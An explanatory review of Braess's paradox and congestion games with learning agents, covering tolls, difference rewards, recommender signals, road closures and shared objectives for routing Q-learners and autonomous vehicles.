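On the Braess network, equilibrium is bad for everyone, so drivers could benefit from not settling into it. *Choice of routes in congested traffic networks* (Amnon Rapoport and co-authors, 2009) tested this with groups of 18 people. With experience, the players moved towards the equilibrium routes even though their earnings fell sharply. This is evidence against human drivers benefiting from the kind of cycles that Carissimo and colleagues found among Q-learners.

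The effect of more information can reverse as players learn. In *Congestion Information and Efficiency*, Noussair and Qiao (2026) varied how many players could see past congestion. Informing everyone made traffic less efficient at first, but later, groups in which some or all players had the information did better than groups without it.

The game's payoffs explain why information could help in the end. In the *Online Appendices to Congestion Information and Efficiency* (2025), six drivers choose between two routes. The first costs each driver 1 for every driver on it, and the second costs each driver 2 for every driver on it. When four drivers take the first route and two take the second, each driver's cost is 4, and this split is both an equilibrium and the optimum. Information that brings drivers closer to equilibrium therefore lowers the average cost, while on the Braess network it would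 raise it.

Noussair and Qiao also simulated the game for 40 rounds with a standard model of human learning. At the model's best setting in each case, the average cost was 4.59 with nobody informed, 4.09 with half the players informed and 4.12 with all informed. When everyone saw the same congestion, too many switched at once. The value of information to one player also fell quickly as others got it. The first informed player could save more than 1.5 per round and the second at most 0.5, and a player gained nothing once three others were informed.

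### Navigation apps

Navigation apps raise the same issue in real traffic because they help millions of drivers look for their own fastest route. Most evidence on how this affects overall traffic comes from models.

Suppose that only app users know about the crossing link on the Braess network. If a quarter of drivers have the app, their trips take 1.25 and everyone else's take 1.63. The average rises from 1.50 to 1.53, but a company that looked only at its own users would see a large saving. If half of drivers have the app, their trips take 1.50, the same as everyone's did before the app existed, and the others' take 1.75. If the other half then install it, every trip takes 2, so even the new users lose by learning about the link. *Informational Braess' Paradox* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi Kakhaki and colleagues, 2019) studies such games in general, with users who know about different roads and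 can take only routes made up of roads they know.

Networks of this kind may not be rare. In Youn and colleagues' model of Boston, closing any one of six road segments would have shortened trips at equilibrium. That result applies only to the one trip they modelled, at its worst traffic level.

Apps can also help, for example by warning drivers about an accident. De Palma, Arnott and Lindsey (1991) modelled a morning rush hour in which the capacities of two routes vary at random and commuters choose both a route and a departure time. They found that giving all drivers perfect information lowered expected travel costs, but they questioned the general assumption that route guidance reduces congestion, because drivers respond to guidance by changing their behaviour.

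In *Measuring regret in routing* (2018), Théophile Cabannes and co-authors simulated growing use of navigation apps and found that traffic moved closer to Nash equilibrium. If that also happens on real roads, the apps will help where drivers now lose time by missing faster routes and the equilibrium is nearly optimal. They will hurt where drivers' ignorance of faster routes keeps traffic away from a bad equilibrium.

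Field evidence is much weaker. Journalists have reported that apps send drivers through residential streets, which suggests that apps move traffic but not that they lengthen the average trip. The Singapore study tracked routes and travel times without comparing app users with other drivers. A convincing field test would change the app's advice in some areas or on some days and measure the travel times of all drivers there, including those without the app. Randomly assigning individual drivers would not be enough, because each driver's route also affects the comparison group. Kreindler's experiment in Bangalore handled a similar problem by measuring how individual commuters responded to charges, then using a model to estimate the effect on overall traffic.

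### What carries over to Q-learners

The price of anarchy depends on the roads, the demand and what travellers try to minimise. A modelled estimate for human traffic therefore also applies to Q-learners that make the same trips on the same roads and minimise only travel time. A ratio based on observed human behaviour applies less well because it reflects habits, ignorance and preferences that the learners may not share.

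Human drivers and Q-learners do seem to share some features of learning. Selten and colleagues reproduced their main results with simulated players that learned by reinforcement. Each player chose among four strategies (take the main road, take the side road, switch after a bad trip, or switch after a good one) with probabilities proportional to the total payoff each strategy had earned so far. A single trip matters less as these totals grow, so the model works somewhat like Q-learning with a falling learning rate. Noussair and Qiao found that their players' switching fitted models in which people rely on a small sample of past experiences. A Q-learner with a high learning rate also relies on few trips, but always on the most recent ones.

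Human traffic may be more stable than traffic made up of identical learners because people respond differently to congestion. When a road is crowded, players who switch after bad trips leave it and players who respond the opposite way stay, so the whole group is less likely to move at once. An operator that installs the same Q-learner with the same starting estimates in every vehicle loses this protection unless random exploration replaces it.

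The size of the learning loss does not carry over from Q-learners to people. The human players in Selten and colleagues' experiment were within about 3% of the optimum over only 200 rounds. In simulated Ingolstadt, deep Q-learners' trips were 14% longer than the human baseline after 6,000 days of training. A city with a price of anarchy close to 1 could therefore still lose a lot of time by handing route choice to poorly trained vehicles.

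## Reducing the loss by changing the reward

When selfish incentives cause the loss, the direct remedy is to make each agent's reward account for the delay it causes others. An operator can charge drivers a toll or subtract the same amount from the reward a vehicle learns from. If agents learn well, both methods change route choice in the same way. But a vehicle's owner can remove the subtracted term from the reward, which they can't do with a toll.

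### A toll equal to the harm

If a link carries traffic x and each trip on it takes time c(x), the total time spent there is x · c(x). One more unit of traffic raises that total by c(x) + x · c′(x), where c(x) is the new traveller's own travel time and x · c′(x) is the delay added for everyone else on the link. A marginal-cost toll charges the new traveller x · c′(x), so their travel time plus the toll equals the full increase in total time.

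On the Braess network, the toll raises the cost of a narrow road from x to 2x. The wide roads and the free link have no toll because their travel times don't depend on traffic.

| Fraction crossing | Time: crossing / outer route | Time plus toll: crossing / outer route |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 / 1.50 | 2.00 / 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 / 1.75 | 3.00 / 2.50 |
| 1 | 2.00 / 2.00 | 4.00 / 3.00 |

At the even split, time and tolls add up to 2 on all three routes, so no one gains by crossing. With 100 agents, the exact toll is 0.01 for each other agent on the link. An agent on the upper route then has a travel time of 1.50 and pays 0.49 in tolls. Crossing would cut its time to 1.01 but raise its tolls to 0.99, increasing the total by 0.01.

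A noisy learner will often miss a difference of 0.01, but mistakes near the optimum add little to the average time. If a tenth of the agents cross, the average is 1.505 instead of 1.50. In the quantal response equilibrium for softmax learners with a temperature of 0.1, about 70% of agents cross without tolls, and the average time is 1.74. With tolls, about one agent in eight crosses, and the average is 1.51.

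Tolls can also make learning less stable, because they make costs rise more steeply with traffic. On the two identical roads that Chotibut and colleagues studied, the selfish equilibrium is already optimal, so a toll cannot improve it. But the toll doubles a, the number that measures how strongly the population reacts to a difference in cost. Without the toll, at a = 6, the traffic settles at the optimum. With the toll, a is 12, and the traffic swings between the roads forever, at about 1.74 times the optimal travel time. An engineer who adds a toll may therefore also have to make the agents' learning steps smaller.

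If drivers pay tolls in money, someone also has to decide what happens to the revenue. On the Braess network, each driver ends up with 1.5 in travel time and 0.5 in tolls. The total of 2 equals the travel time at the bad equilibrium, so drivers gain only if they get the money back in some form. A term in a vehicle's reward avoids this problem because no money changes hands, and the passenger arrives sooner.

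### Difference rewards

A toll formula requires a delay curve for every link. A difference reward needs only a way to estimate how the system would have performed without the agent:

Dᵢ = G(everyone) − G(everyone except i)

Here G is system performance, which in traffic is the negative of total travel time. The second term leaves out agent i, so it stays the same whichever route the agent takes. When the agent switches routes, its reward therefore changes by exactly as much as G does, so any switch that increases its reward also improves system performance.

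Writing out the two totals shows the link to tolls. Their difference is Dᵢ = −eᵢ − mᵢ, where eᵢ is the agent's own travel time and mᵢ is its marginal cost, the extra time its presence causes everyone else. Many researchers use the more general reward −eᵢ − βmᵢ, where the weight β sets how much the harm to others counts. The agent is selfish when β = 0 and receives the difference reward when β = 1.

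Under difference rewards, the social optimum is always an equilibrium, but there may be worse equilibria too, where total travel time can fall only if several agents change routes together.

Tumer and Wolpert (2000), in *Collective Intelligence and Braess' Paradox*, applied the idea to routers that forward data packets. They called the reward the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film, because it compares the world with one in which the agent never existed. They wanted a reward that rises only when system performance rises, and from which an agent can learn. Rewarding every agent with the system's total performance meets the first requirement, but in a large system an agent can hardly detect its own effect on the total. Subtracting the performance the system would have without the agent removes much of the variation that other agents cause.

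Tumer and Wolpert compared learning routers with idealised shortest-path routers, which had access to all recent loads and always used the lowest-cost path. The learning routers estimated rewards from the most similar past situation, then chose at random between the route these estimates favoured and the shortest path. On a Braess-type network with a load of four, adding a link raised the cost per packet from 72.0 to 87.4 for the shortest-path routers, but only from 72.3 to 73.4 for the learning routers. On a second network with uneven traffic, the cost was 23% higher with shortest-path routing than with learning (99.5 against 81.0).

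The first result is weaker evidence for difference rewards than it seems. To compute an agent's reward, Tumer and Wolpert subtracted the cost that would remain without any of the traffic sharing that agent's destination. All packets on that network had the same destination, so the subtracted cost was zero and each learner's reward was the total cost. The second network had two destinations, so it comes closer to a real test.

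*Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (Wolpert and Tumer, 2002) reports excess costs of up to 32% for shortest-path routing. It also points out that a packet sent now can slow packets that arrive later, so a reward based only on current traffic still leaves out part of the harm. Similarly, a driver who sets out at the start of the rush hour can slow drivers who set out later.

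Grunitzki, Ramos and Bazzan (2014), in *Individual versus Difference Rewards on Reinforcement Learning for Route Choice*, applied difference rewards to Q-learning drivers. They trained one population on individual travel times and another on difference rewards, and the second had the lower overall travel time.

### Tolls that a learner can compute from its own trip

Computing a difference reward normally takes a central operator who knows everyone's travel times. Ramos, da Silva and colleagues (2020), in *Toll-based reinforcement learning for efficient equilibria in route choice*, found a shortcut for common delay curves. If a link takes F when empty and F + pxᵏ with traffic x, the toll x · c′(x) is kpxᵏ. That is k times the delay above the empty-road time. A vehicle that knows k and F can therefore work out its own toll after the trip:

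reward = −[travel time + k × (travel time − empty-road time)]

With the fourth-power curve that traffic engineers often use, a trip that takes 12 minutes instead of 10 carries a toll worth 8 minutes, so the reward is −20. The rest is ordinary Q-learning, with exploration and learning rates that shrink over time.

Charging after the trip lets the toll match that day's traffic. Ramos and colleagues illustrate this with ten drivers on Pigou's two roads, where the right toll on the narrow road equals the number of drivers on it. Suppose an operator instead announces each day's toll from the previous day's traffic, and the number of drivers on the narrow road goes from six to ten to five over three days. Drivers then pay 6 instead of 10 on the second day and 10 instead of 5 on the third.

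Ramos and colleagues tested the method on 15 networks, with between 1,700 and 360,600 drivers. They report that it made trips 9.1% faster on average. That average depends heavily on the choice of networks, 11 of which are variants of Braess's:

| Network | Selfish Q-learning, time above the optimum | With tolls | With difference rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 11 Braess-type networks | 12.0% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
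| Anaheim | 1.4% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Eastern Massachusetts | 3.9% | 1.6% | 2.9% |
| Sioux Falls | 1.3% | 0.5% | 0.6% |

On the three city networks, the gain from tolls averaged 1.3 percentage points. Difference rewards did about as well overall, so the toll's main advantage is that each vehicle can calculate it alone.

Ramos and colleagues also offer a proof that their learners converge to the optimum, but it has a gap, so the experiments support the method better than the proof does. The proof assumes that agents try every route infinitely often. But the exploration rate in round t is μᵗ, so with μ = 0.999 an agent explores only about 1,000 times, however long it runs.

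The shortcut also assumes that an agent's own delay is proportional to the delay it causes others. At a junction with a give-way sign, a vehicle on the priority road may lose no time while it holds up others. Its toll would then be zero, although it causes most of the delay.

Money tolls raise a further problem because drivers differ in how much they care about money. In their work on drivers with heterogeneous preferences, Ramos and colleagues charged more to drivers who said they cared less about money. When preferences varied widely, average travel time across the networks ended 0.2% above the optimum, compared with 2.0% under uniform tolls. Drivers could pay less under this scheme by exaggerating how much they care about money, so the system checks every 100 rounds whether their choices match their reports and fines those whose choices do not. It can also return revenue in equal shares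 to drivers with the same origin and destination, which does not change how they rank their routes.

### Agents that learn to share rewards

In all these methods a designer decides how much others' delay should count, but the agents in *D3C* learn this themselves. Each agent divides its own loss among the group using weights that add up to 1, then minimises the mixture of losses it receives. The total loss stays the same, so no one has to supply extra rewards. Every agent starts with 99% of the weight on itself and changes its weights only when its loss rises.

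On the paper's four-driver Braess network, selfish learners ended at 80/65 of the optimal cost. With reward sharing, the average cost over 1,000 runs was close to the optimum.

These drivers followed exact gradients, so they had to know how every other driver's loss responded to their own actions. The paper also describes a version for ordinary reinforcement learning, in which agents try out new weights for a while and need to share only their rewards. The researchers tested that version on grid games but not on roads. In a city, an agent that shared rewards with everyone would also struggle to detect its own effect on an average over so many trips, as the altruistic vehicles in Csömör did.

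### A social reward as an aid to learning

In October 2025, Psarou and colleagues tried a marginal-cost reward at the give-way junction where selfish learners had failed in their earlier work. The twelve human drivers stayed on the short route, which is best for everyone, and ten vehicles had to learn to do the same. To measure a vehicle's harm, the researchers reran the day without it and compared the other drivers' travel times. They tested one reward that counted the delay to other learning vehicles and another that counted the delay to all drivers. Averaged over all 22 drivers, trips took this many seconds when the simulator was deterministic:

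| Method | Selfish reward | Plus delay to other learning vehicles | Plus delay to all drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | 65.4 | 54.5 | 54.2 |
| MAPPO | 63.3 | 54.6 | 54.1 |
| Independent deep Q-learning | 67.5 | 53.6 | 55.1 |

The optimum is 53.1. The vehicles also came close to the best joint choice much sooner than selfish learners had in the earlier work. UCB and MAPPO took about 100 days, and deep Q-learning took about 400.

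The new reward helped by making the right route easier to recognise, not by removing a bad incentive, since the optimum was already an equilibrium for selfish vehicles. In the simplified junction with invented numbers, a selfish vehicle learns to avoid the short route because that route averages 68 seconds while the other learners choose at random, against 65 on the priority road. But each vehicle on the priority road delays every driver on the short route by 4 seconds. If twelve human drivers also use the short route, taking the priority road saves the vehicle 3 seconds and adds a total of 66 seconds to the others' journeys. When the reward includes this delay, the short route is better for each vehicle by 63 seconds during the random phase. Even if all nine other learners take the priority road, the short route is still better by 27 seconds, so the bad equilibrium disappears.

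At the real junction, small delays add up in the same way. On one sample day, a vehicle on the priority road delayed another learner by 21 seconds, and a vehicle that left after that learner delayed it by 9.6 seconds.

In this experiment, Psarou and colleagues passed each delay through a function that limits it to at most 1, to stop extreme values from dominating, and then multiplied the sum by β = 200. The resulting reward is not a difference reward, and it weights harm to others far more heavily than the vehicle's own travel time. This weighting caused no problem here because the route that is best for others is also best for the vehicle.

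### Whether the equilibria stay the same

Psarou and colleagues argue that the added term leaves the equilibria unchanged. At the junction, they checked all 1,024 joint choices and found the same single equilibrium for every weight they tried from 0 to 100. But their general proof assumes that a switch that shortens an agent's own trip never lengthens the other agents' trips overall.

This assumption fails on the Braess network. At the even split, an agent that crosses saves 0.49 but adds a total of 0.50 to the other agents' travel times. When everyone crosses, an agent that moves to the upper route keeps the same travel time but saves each of the 99 others 0.01. Any positive weight β makes that move worthwhile, so having all agents cross is no longer an equilibrium.

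If a network's only equilibrium is bad, its operator would want a reward that changes the equilibrium. A reward that preserved every equilibrium could help agents find a good one only if one already existed.

Psarou and colleagues also tested the road network of Saint-Arnoult, a French town, where the equilibrium and the optimum differ. Ten of 111 drivers became learning vehicles and trained for 300 days with UCB and β = 0.3. Total travel time was 27,493.9 seconds with selfish vehicles and 27,488.8 seconds when the reward included the delay to all drivers. The difference of about 5 seconds, or 0.02%, is less than the 15.6-second spread reported for the selfish runs. When the reward counted only the delay to other learning vehicles, the total was 0.9 seconds higher than with selfish vehicles.

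The ten vehicles together saved 7.2 seconds, almost exactly what one of them saved on its own trip of over six minutes. The human drivers together lost about 2 seconds. The test provides no real evidence either way about bad equilibria, because it used so few vehicles and such short training.

### The Ingolstadt experiment

A much larger experiment followed in October 2026. Psarou and colleagues simulated 1,035 trips in Ingolstadt, let human drivers learn for 300 days, and then replaced 40% of them with vehicles that trained for 10,000 days. Each vehicle was an independent learner. It used REINFORCE, a method that adjusts the probability of each route directly instead of estimating its value. This time the marginal cost entered the reward without a limit, in the form −eᵢ − βmᵢ. The table shows the change in travel time from the period before the vehicles arrived, with the spread over three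 runs. Positive numbers mean shorter trips:

| Reward | Learning vehicles | Human drivers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish, β = 0 | +3.74% ± 0.75 | −1.66% ± 0.19 | +0.50% ± 0.41 |
| Marginal cost, β = 0.1 | +3.79% ± 0.71 | −1.06% ± 0.17 | +0.88% ± 0.39 |

The vehicles' extra gain of 0.05 points is much smaller than the spread, so these figures show only that vehicles did not do noticeably worse when they took others into account. They do not support the conclusion by Psarou and colleagues that the vehicles did better. The human drivers' improvement of 0.60 points is more than three times the spread in either row, so it is probably real, although there were only three runs.

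The overall improvement of 0.38 points is about as large as its spread. But human drivers, who make up 60% of the traffic, account for 0.36 points of the improvement, while most of the spread comes from the vehicles, whose results barely changed. The overall gain is therefore more credible than comparing the totals directly suggests.

The 0.60% is also small, about a second and a half on a trip of about four minutes. Human drivers are still worse off than before the vehicles arrived.

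### Why a larger weight made things worse

If learning worked perfectly, a larger β should have helped more. At equilibrium on the two textbook networks, the average travel time is:

| β | Braess network | Pigou's two roads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.83 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 1.50 | 0.92 |

On Pigou's roads, a weight β above 1 drives too many agents off the narrow road. Between 0 and 1, however, raising the weight should never increase total cost in a congestion game whose agents reach the best equilibrium for their rewards. An agent's cost, own time plus β times harm, equals (1 − β) × own time + β × (own time + harm). When an agent switches, Rosenthal's potential changes by as much as the agent's own time, and total cost changes by as much as own time plus harm. Selfish switching under the new reward therefore lowers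 (1 − β) × potential + β × total cost. The more weight this mixture gives to total cost, the lower total cost is in the arrangement that minimises the mixture.

In Ingolstadt, the best result came at β = 0.1. Raising β to 0.2 improved the human drivers' figure by another 0.1 points but worsened the vehicles' by 1.3 points and the total by 0.5. At β = 0.5, the vehicles' figure and the total worsened further. In Provins, the other town in the study, the total worsened at β = 1.

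These results look like failed learning. With β = 0.2, a vehicle should give up a second of its own time only if that saves others at least five seconds. Yet when β rose from 0.1 to 0.2, the vehicles lost about nine seconds for every second that human drivers gained. Real junctions do not fit the congestion-game model exactly, so total travel time might rise somewhat at intermediate weights even with good learners. That would not explain a rise at β = 1, where an agent's reward changes exactly with total travel time in any simulator.

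Noise is one likely cause. Removing a vehicle changes who arrives first at a junction, which affects other trips in ways that have little to do with the vehicle's route. Suppose each of 400 other trips randomly becomes about 3 seconds longer or shorter. Their total then typically varies by 60 seconds, while vehicles gain only about 9 seconds a trip by choosing their own routes well. This noise typically shifts the reward by 6 seconds at β = 0.1 and by 30 seconds at β = 0.5. A vehicle would therefore need about 25 times as many trips at β = 0.5 as at β = 0.1 to detect the same difference in its own travel time.

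The size of the learning steps may matter too. REINFORCE changes a route's probability in proportion to the reward, so a larger β means larger steps unless the engineer rescales the rewards. A larger β also makes vehicles react more strongly to congestion, as tolls do on two identical roads. With fourth-power delay curves, β = 1 makes each vehicle's penalty rise five times as steeply with traffic.

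Psarou and colleagues did not separate these causes, but an operator could start by taking vehicles trained with β = 0.1 and continuing their training with β = 1 and much smaller steps. If total time then falls, the larger weight was sound and the original training caused the problem. If it rises, averaging each marginal cost over several simulations with different random seeds would show whether noise is responsible.

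### The cost of the extra simulations

Calculating a vehicle's marginal cost for one day requires a separate simulation without that vehicle. For 414 vehicles over 10,000 days, that makes about 4.1 million extra runs, compared with 10,000 for selfish training. The runs for one day can be done in parallel, but this doesn't reduce the total amount of computation.

To reduce it, Psarou and colleagues gave the social reward only to the vehicles whose route choices seemed to affect total travel time most. They ranked the vehicles with 800,000 simulated days of varied route choices, which count towards the cost:

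| Vehicles with the social reward | Extra simulations, including the ranking | Change for human drivers | Share of the full improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4.1 million | −1.06% | 100% |
| Top 50% | 2.9 million | −1.17% | 82% |
| Top 40% | 2.5 million | −1.25% | 68% |
| Top 10% | 1.2 million | −1.50% | 27% |
| Random 10% | 0.4 million | −1.60% | 10% |

The ranking helps less than the table suggests. A random tenth of the vehicles brought a tenth of the improvement. If that proportion holds, 1.2 million simulations would cover about 29% of the vehicles at random and bring about 29% of the improvement, slightly more than the top 10% did. For the top 40%, the same calculation gives a random group 59% of the improvement, modestly less than the ranked group brought. Ranking would help more if an operator could reuse one ranking for many training runs.

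### The incentive to defect

In the test with the top 10%, trips became 0.18% longer for the vehicles with the social reward and 4.21% shorter for the selfish ones, so an owner who saw these figures would want a selfish vehicle.

The comparison overstates what an owner could gain by switching, because the researchers chose the socially rewarded 10% of vehicles for their large effect on traffic, and these vehicles may have less to gain from any reward. When the researchers chose the 10% at random, the socially rewarded vehicles gained 3.45% and the selfish ones 3.78%, a difference well within the spread. A direct test would be to retrain one vehicle with the selfish reward while all the others kept their policies.

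Where the equilibrium is bad, agents clearly have an incentive to return to the selfish reward. If all agents on the Braess network have learned from difference rewards, each has a travel time of 1.5. An agent that switches back to the selfish reward takes the crossing link and cuts its time to 1.01. Each further agent that switches also shortens its own trip, until all of them cross and each has a travel time of 2.

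A company that runs the whole fleet can prevent this by installing the same reward in every vehicle, though its customers may still prefer a rival whose cars prioritise their own passengers. Where vehicles have separate owners, a money toll is more robust, since owners have to pay it even if their vehicles' rewards ignore delays to others. The toll affects a vehicle's choices only if its reward includes the toll as well as the travel time, but the owner has good reason to include it because the owner pays.

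## Reducing the loss by changing information, options or training

An operator who cannot charge tolls or alter the vehicles' rewards can still change what the agents observe, which routes they may take or how they train.

### Steering learners with signals

A Q-learner that observes a state keeps separate estimates for each state. If an operator sends each learner a signal before each trip, and the learner treats that signal as its state, the operator can choose which set of estimates the learner consults. The learner can still take any route. Carissimo and colleagues tested how far such signals can steer a population.

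They began with the Braess network without its free link, where an even split is both the equilibrium and the optimum. All 100 learners start with an estimated cost of 1.5 for both routes and go up when estimates tie. Without changing signals they tend to switch routes together, and each trip takes almost 2. Two steps prevent this:

1. In the first round, the operator sends everyone signal A. They all go up at a cost of 2. With α = 0.01, their estimate for going up after signal A worsens from 1.5 to 1.505.
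2. From then on, the operator sends A to one half and B to the other. Learners that receive A now go down. Those that receive B still have tied estimates and go up. Every trip takes 1.5, as the learners expected, so apart from random exploration nobody changes route.

With the free link open, steering is harder because crossing is never slower than the other routes. In each round, the recommender of Carissimo and colleagues does the following:

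1. It looks up which route each learner would take after each possible signal.
2. It treats learners who would take the same route after every signal as fixed, works out the best split for the rest, and estimates the cost of each route from that split.
3. It calculates how much a trip would change the learner's estimate after each signal.
4. It compares the number of learners it could send to each route with the target of half up and half down.
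5. It chooses signals that fill the outer routes. If a learner would cross after every signal, it sends the one that will most worsen the learner's estimate for crossing.

Suppose crossing costs 1.6 and α is 0.1. A learner estimates the cost of crossing at 1.2 after signal A and 1.8 after signal B. Crossing after B would lower that estimate to 1.78, but crossing after A raises it to 1.24, so the recommender sends A. If the learner's estimate for going up after A is 1.22, it will go up the next time it receives A.

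Additional signals give the recommender more sets of estimates to choose from. If each set independently had a one-in-three chance of favouring the upper route, a learner would have no such set 30% of the time with three signals, but only 0.03% of the time with 20. The recommender must also vary its signals, because a learner that always receives the same one uses a single set of estimates, just as it would without signals.

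The main experiment had between 100 and 900 learners and between 3 and 93 signals, with α = 0.1 and no discounting. Each run lasted 10,000 rounds while exploration decayed to zero, and the researchers repeated each setting 40 times:

| Signals | Where the population ended |
|---|---|
| None | Between the equilibrium and the optimum |
| 3, chosen at random | At the equilibrium |
| 3, chosen by the recommender | About the same as with none, but slightly sooner |
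| 93, chosen by the recommender | Very close to the optimum |

Random signals did worse than none throughout, so the gain came from choosing signals well, not merely from having many. They may do harm because learners consult different estimates from round to round, so they are less likely to leave the crossing route together. On the network without the link, however, where switching together is harmful, random signals shortened trips.

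The result near the optimum depends partly on learners no longer exploring. At the optimum, a learner that tries crossing takes only 1.01. If it had estimated crossing at 1.6, two such trips after the same signal lower the estimate to 1.49, and it then prefers crossing to an outer route at 1.5. Carissimo and colleagues tested constant exploration rates with only three signals, so it is unknown how well 93 signals would work with learners that keep exploring.

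### When signals are worth sending

A fully rational driver on the Braess network would ignore the signals, because no information about other drivers can make an outer route faster than crossing. Signals can therefore steer learners on this network only while the learners' estimates are wrong. Carissimo and colleagues cite a proof that, in a very large crowd, signals create no equilibria beyond the Nash equilibria. They expect that signals can't steer no-regret learners either, although rewards can.

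There is more reason to expect signals to work where the good outcome is already an equilibrium. At the give-way junction, a driver who expects others to follow advice to take the short route does best to follow it too. A plain Q-learner would gain nothing from this advice, because a message that is the same every day would not affect what it learns.

With 900 learners, 93 signals and three routes, the recommender also needs all 251,100 of the learners' estimates in every round, as well as the cost curves and the best split. Carissimo and colleagues call this knowledge unrealistic. The recommender's predictions also assume that learners always take the route with the best estimate, so they can fail when learners explore. A company with this much access to its own vehicles could usually assign their routes directly, so the experiment is more useful as evidence of how learners can be manipulated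 than as a practical way to reduce traffic. A recommender's owner could also use the same method to benefit itself instead of the users.

Reducing travel time also conflicts with learners' trust in the advice. In tests where each of three signals named a route, the researchers measured how often learners preferred the named route. The recommender that concentrated on travel time scored poorly. A version that, where possible, sent only advice learners would follow scored much better but usually left them with longer trips.

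Simpler changes to information do not require a model of each learner. If drivers overreact to the same traffic report, the publisher can average travel times over a longer period or send the report to only some drivers. This can reduce overshooting between parallel roads, but it gives well-informed drivers no reason to leave the Braess link.

### Closing a road

Closing the Braess link cuts every trip's travel time from 2 to 1.5, and the operator needs no access to the vehicles. Better learning cannot undo the gain, because selfish drivers have no faster route to find. The agents hardly need to coordinate. If 100 of them chose between the two remaining routes by coin toss, the average travel time would be 1.505.

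To find the right option to remove, Oesterle and Sharon (2023), in *Socially Optimal Non-Discriminatory Restrictions for Continuous-Action Games*, start from the worst equilibrium:

1. Compute the worst equilibrium with all options available.
2. Ban one of the options that agents use there, and compute the worst equilibrium again.
3. Do the same for each of the other options in use.
4. Repeat the process from each restricted game, and keep the restriction with the best result.

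Banning an option that nobody uses at the worst equilibrium leaves that equilibrium in place, because an agent that cannot gain by switching when it has every option cannot gain when it has fewer. A designer choosing which options to ban can therefore skip these.

On the Braess network, the equilibrium uses both narrow roads and the free link. Only closing the link shortens trips, because closing either narrow road sends everyone along a single outer route, where each trip still takes 2.

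The search can become very large on a real network. Boston's 246 road segments allow 246 single closures but 30,135 pairs. *RAISE the Bar* (Oesterle, Grams and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that no fast algorithm can guarantee a result within a factor of n/2 of the best closure on every network with n junctions, unless P = NP (every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve). The proof allows delay to rise very steeply with traffic. If delay rises linearly, leaving every road open is already within a factor of 4/3 of the best closure.

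Some bad equilibria can't be improved by closing a road. On Pigou's two roads, closing either one leaves every driver with a travel time of 1. A city could instead bar half the drivers from the narrow road each day and swap the halves the next day. The average travel time would fall to 0.75, and every driver would get that same average over two days. The city would have to identify vehicles and enforce the rule, but it would not have to change what drivers try to minimise.

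### Closures when demand changes

A closure that helps one group of travellers can delay another. Oesterle and colleagues built a network from two overlapping Braess networks and computed the equilibrium travel time for each of two trips:

| Roads closed | When most drivers go from 0 to 3 | When most drivers go from A to B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 25 |
| The link between junctions 1 and 2 | 15 | 26 |
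| That link and the road from 0 to 2 | 18 | 24 |

The closure that is best for each trip makes the other trip slower than it would be with every road open. A city could open and close roads as demand changes, but Q-learners would then need to observe which roads are open. Otherwise they would average trips from both situations into one estimate.

Models of real cities show the same dependence. Youn and colleagues found seven links in London and twelve in New York whose closure would have shortened the trip they modelled, and noted that other start and end points could change how many such links there are and where. *D3C* gives the 2009 closure of Broadway near Times Square as a practical example of Braess's paradox. But a closure on its own is weak evidence for the paradox, because drivers may also change when or how they travel.

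Restrictions can also move traffic to other people's streets. Herbert-Faulkner and Macfarlane, in *Mobiliti*, simulated lower speed limits in part of San José. Through traffic on local roads fell by 48% in the study area but rose by 76% on local roads in the city's priority communities elsewhere. An operator must therefore measure traffic beyond the restricted streets. The percentages have different baselines, so they do not show whether total through traffic rose.

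Where drivers value money differently, closing roads can be fairer than charging tolls. On a random network with 59 junctions, Oesterle and colleagues found that closing one road and charging tolls each shortened trips by about 3%. They had searched for a network where closing one road helps, so 3% is not a typical gain. The drivers always took the currently cheapest path and were not Q-learners.

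Each driver had a value of money of 0, 1, 2 or 5, where a higher value means a toll weighs more heavily against time. With tolls, each extra unit of this value added 0.74 time steps to a trip of about 17. Drivers with a value of 5 therefore travelled nearly four steps longer than those with a value of 0, who ignored tolls. With the closure, travel time did not depend on the value of money.

On networks built from several Braess networks, the closures also beat tolls by a few percentage points, probably because drivers differ in how they respond to tolls. Exact tolls would produce the optimum if all drivers gave them the same weight relative to time.

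### A shared objective

If one company owns all the vehicles, it can train them to minimise the group's total travel time. On the Braess network, this removes the conflict between each agent's objective and the group's, but each agent then has to learn how its own choices affect the total.

When 100 agents are split evenly between the upper and lower routes, the total is 150. It rises to 150.01 if one agent crosses, or to 150.02 if another agent switches from the upper to the lower route instead. An agent that sees only the total can easily mistake the effect of another agent's choice for the effect of its own.

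Akman and colleagues found that the prediction error of the altruistic vehicles in Csömör fell steadily during training, while their rewards improved little. The selfish vehicles had noisier prediction errors but ended with much shorter trips. An average over many trips is easy to predict whichever route a vehicle takes, so a low prediction error does not show that the vehicle has learned which route is better.

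Agents can pursue a shared objective without a central controller. In *Multi-Agent congestion cost minimization with linear function approximations*, Trivedi and Hemachandra (2023) let each agent keep its actions and costs private but share the parameters of its cost estimate with its neighbours. Each agent adjusts its parameters to fit the costs it observes, then averages them with its neighbours' parameters. As a result, all the agents learn to estimate the group's average cost.

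In tests on a two-node network, average regret was close to zero with two or three agents. These tests were far smaller than city scale, and the method still requires each agent to have the locations of all the others. It also assumes that agents share a goal. A selfish owner could gain by sharing false parameters.

### Training together and acting separately

Central training can make an agent's own effect easier to detect. During training, a program called a critic evaluates the agents' decisions using all of their observations and actions. *MAGNNET* (2025) uses this method to assign tasks to autonomous vehicles. After training, each vehicle acts without the critic, using its own policy and local information.

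A critic that has every agent's choices helps with moving targets. It can attribute a change in travel time to the traffic, and its old records stay valid because the same combination of routes still produces the same travel times.

A critic can also give each agent credit for its own contribution. *A Semi Centralized Training Decentralized Execution Architecture* (2025) describes a traffic-light method in which the critic estimates how the result would have differed if one junction had acted differently. This resembles a difference reward, but the critic learns the comparison, so the method doesn't need a separate simulation for each agent.

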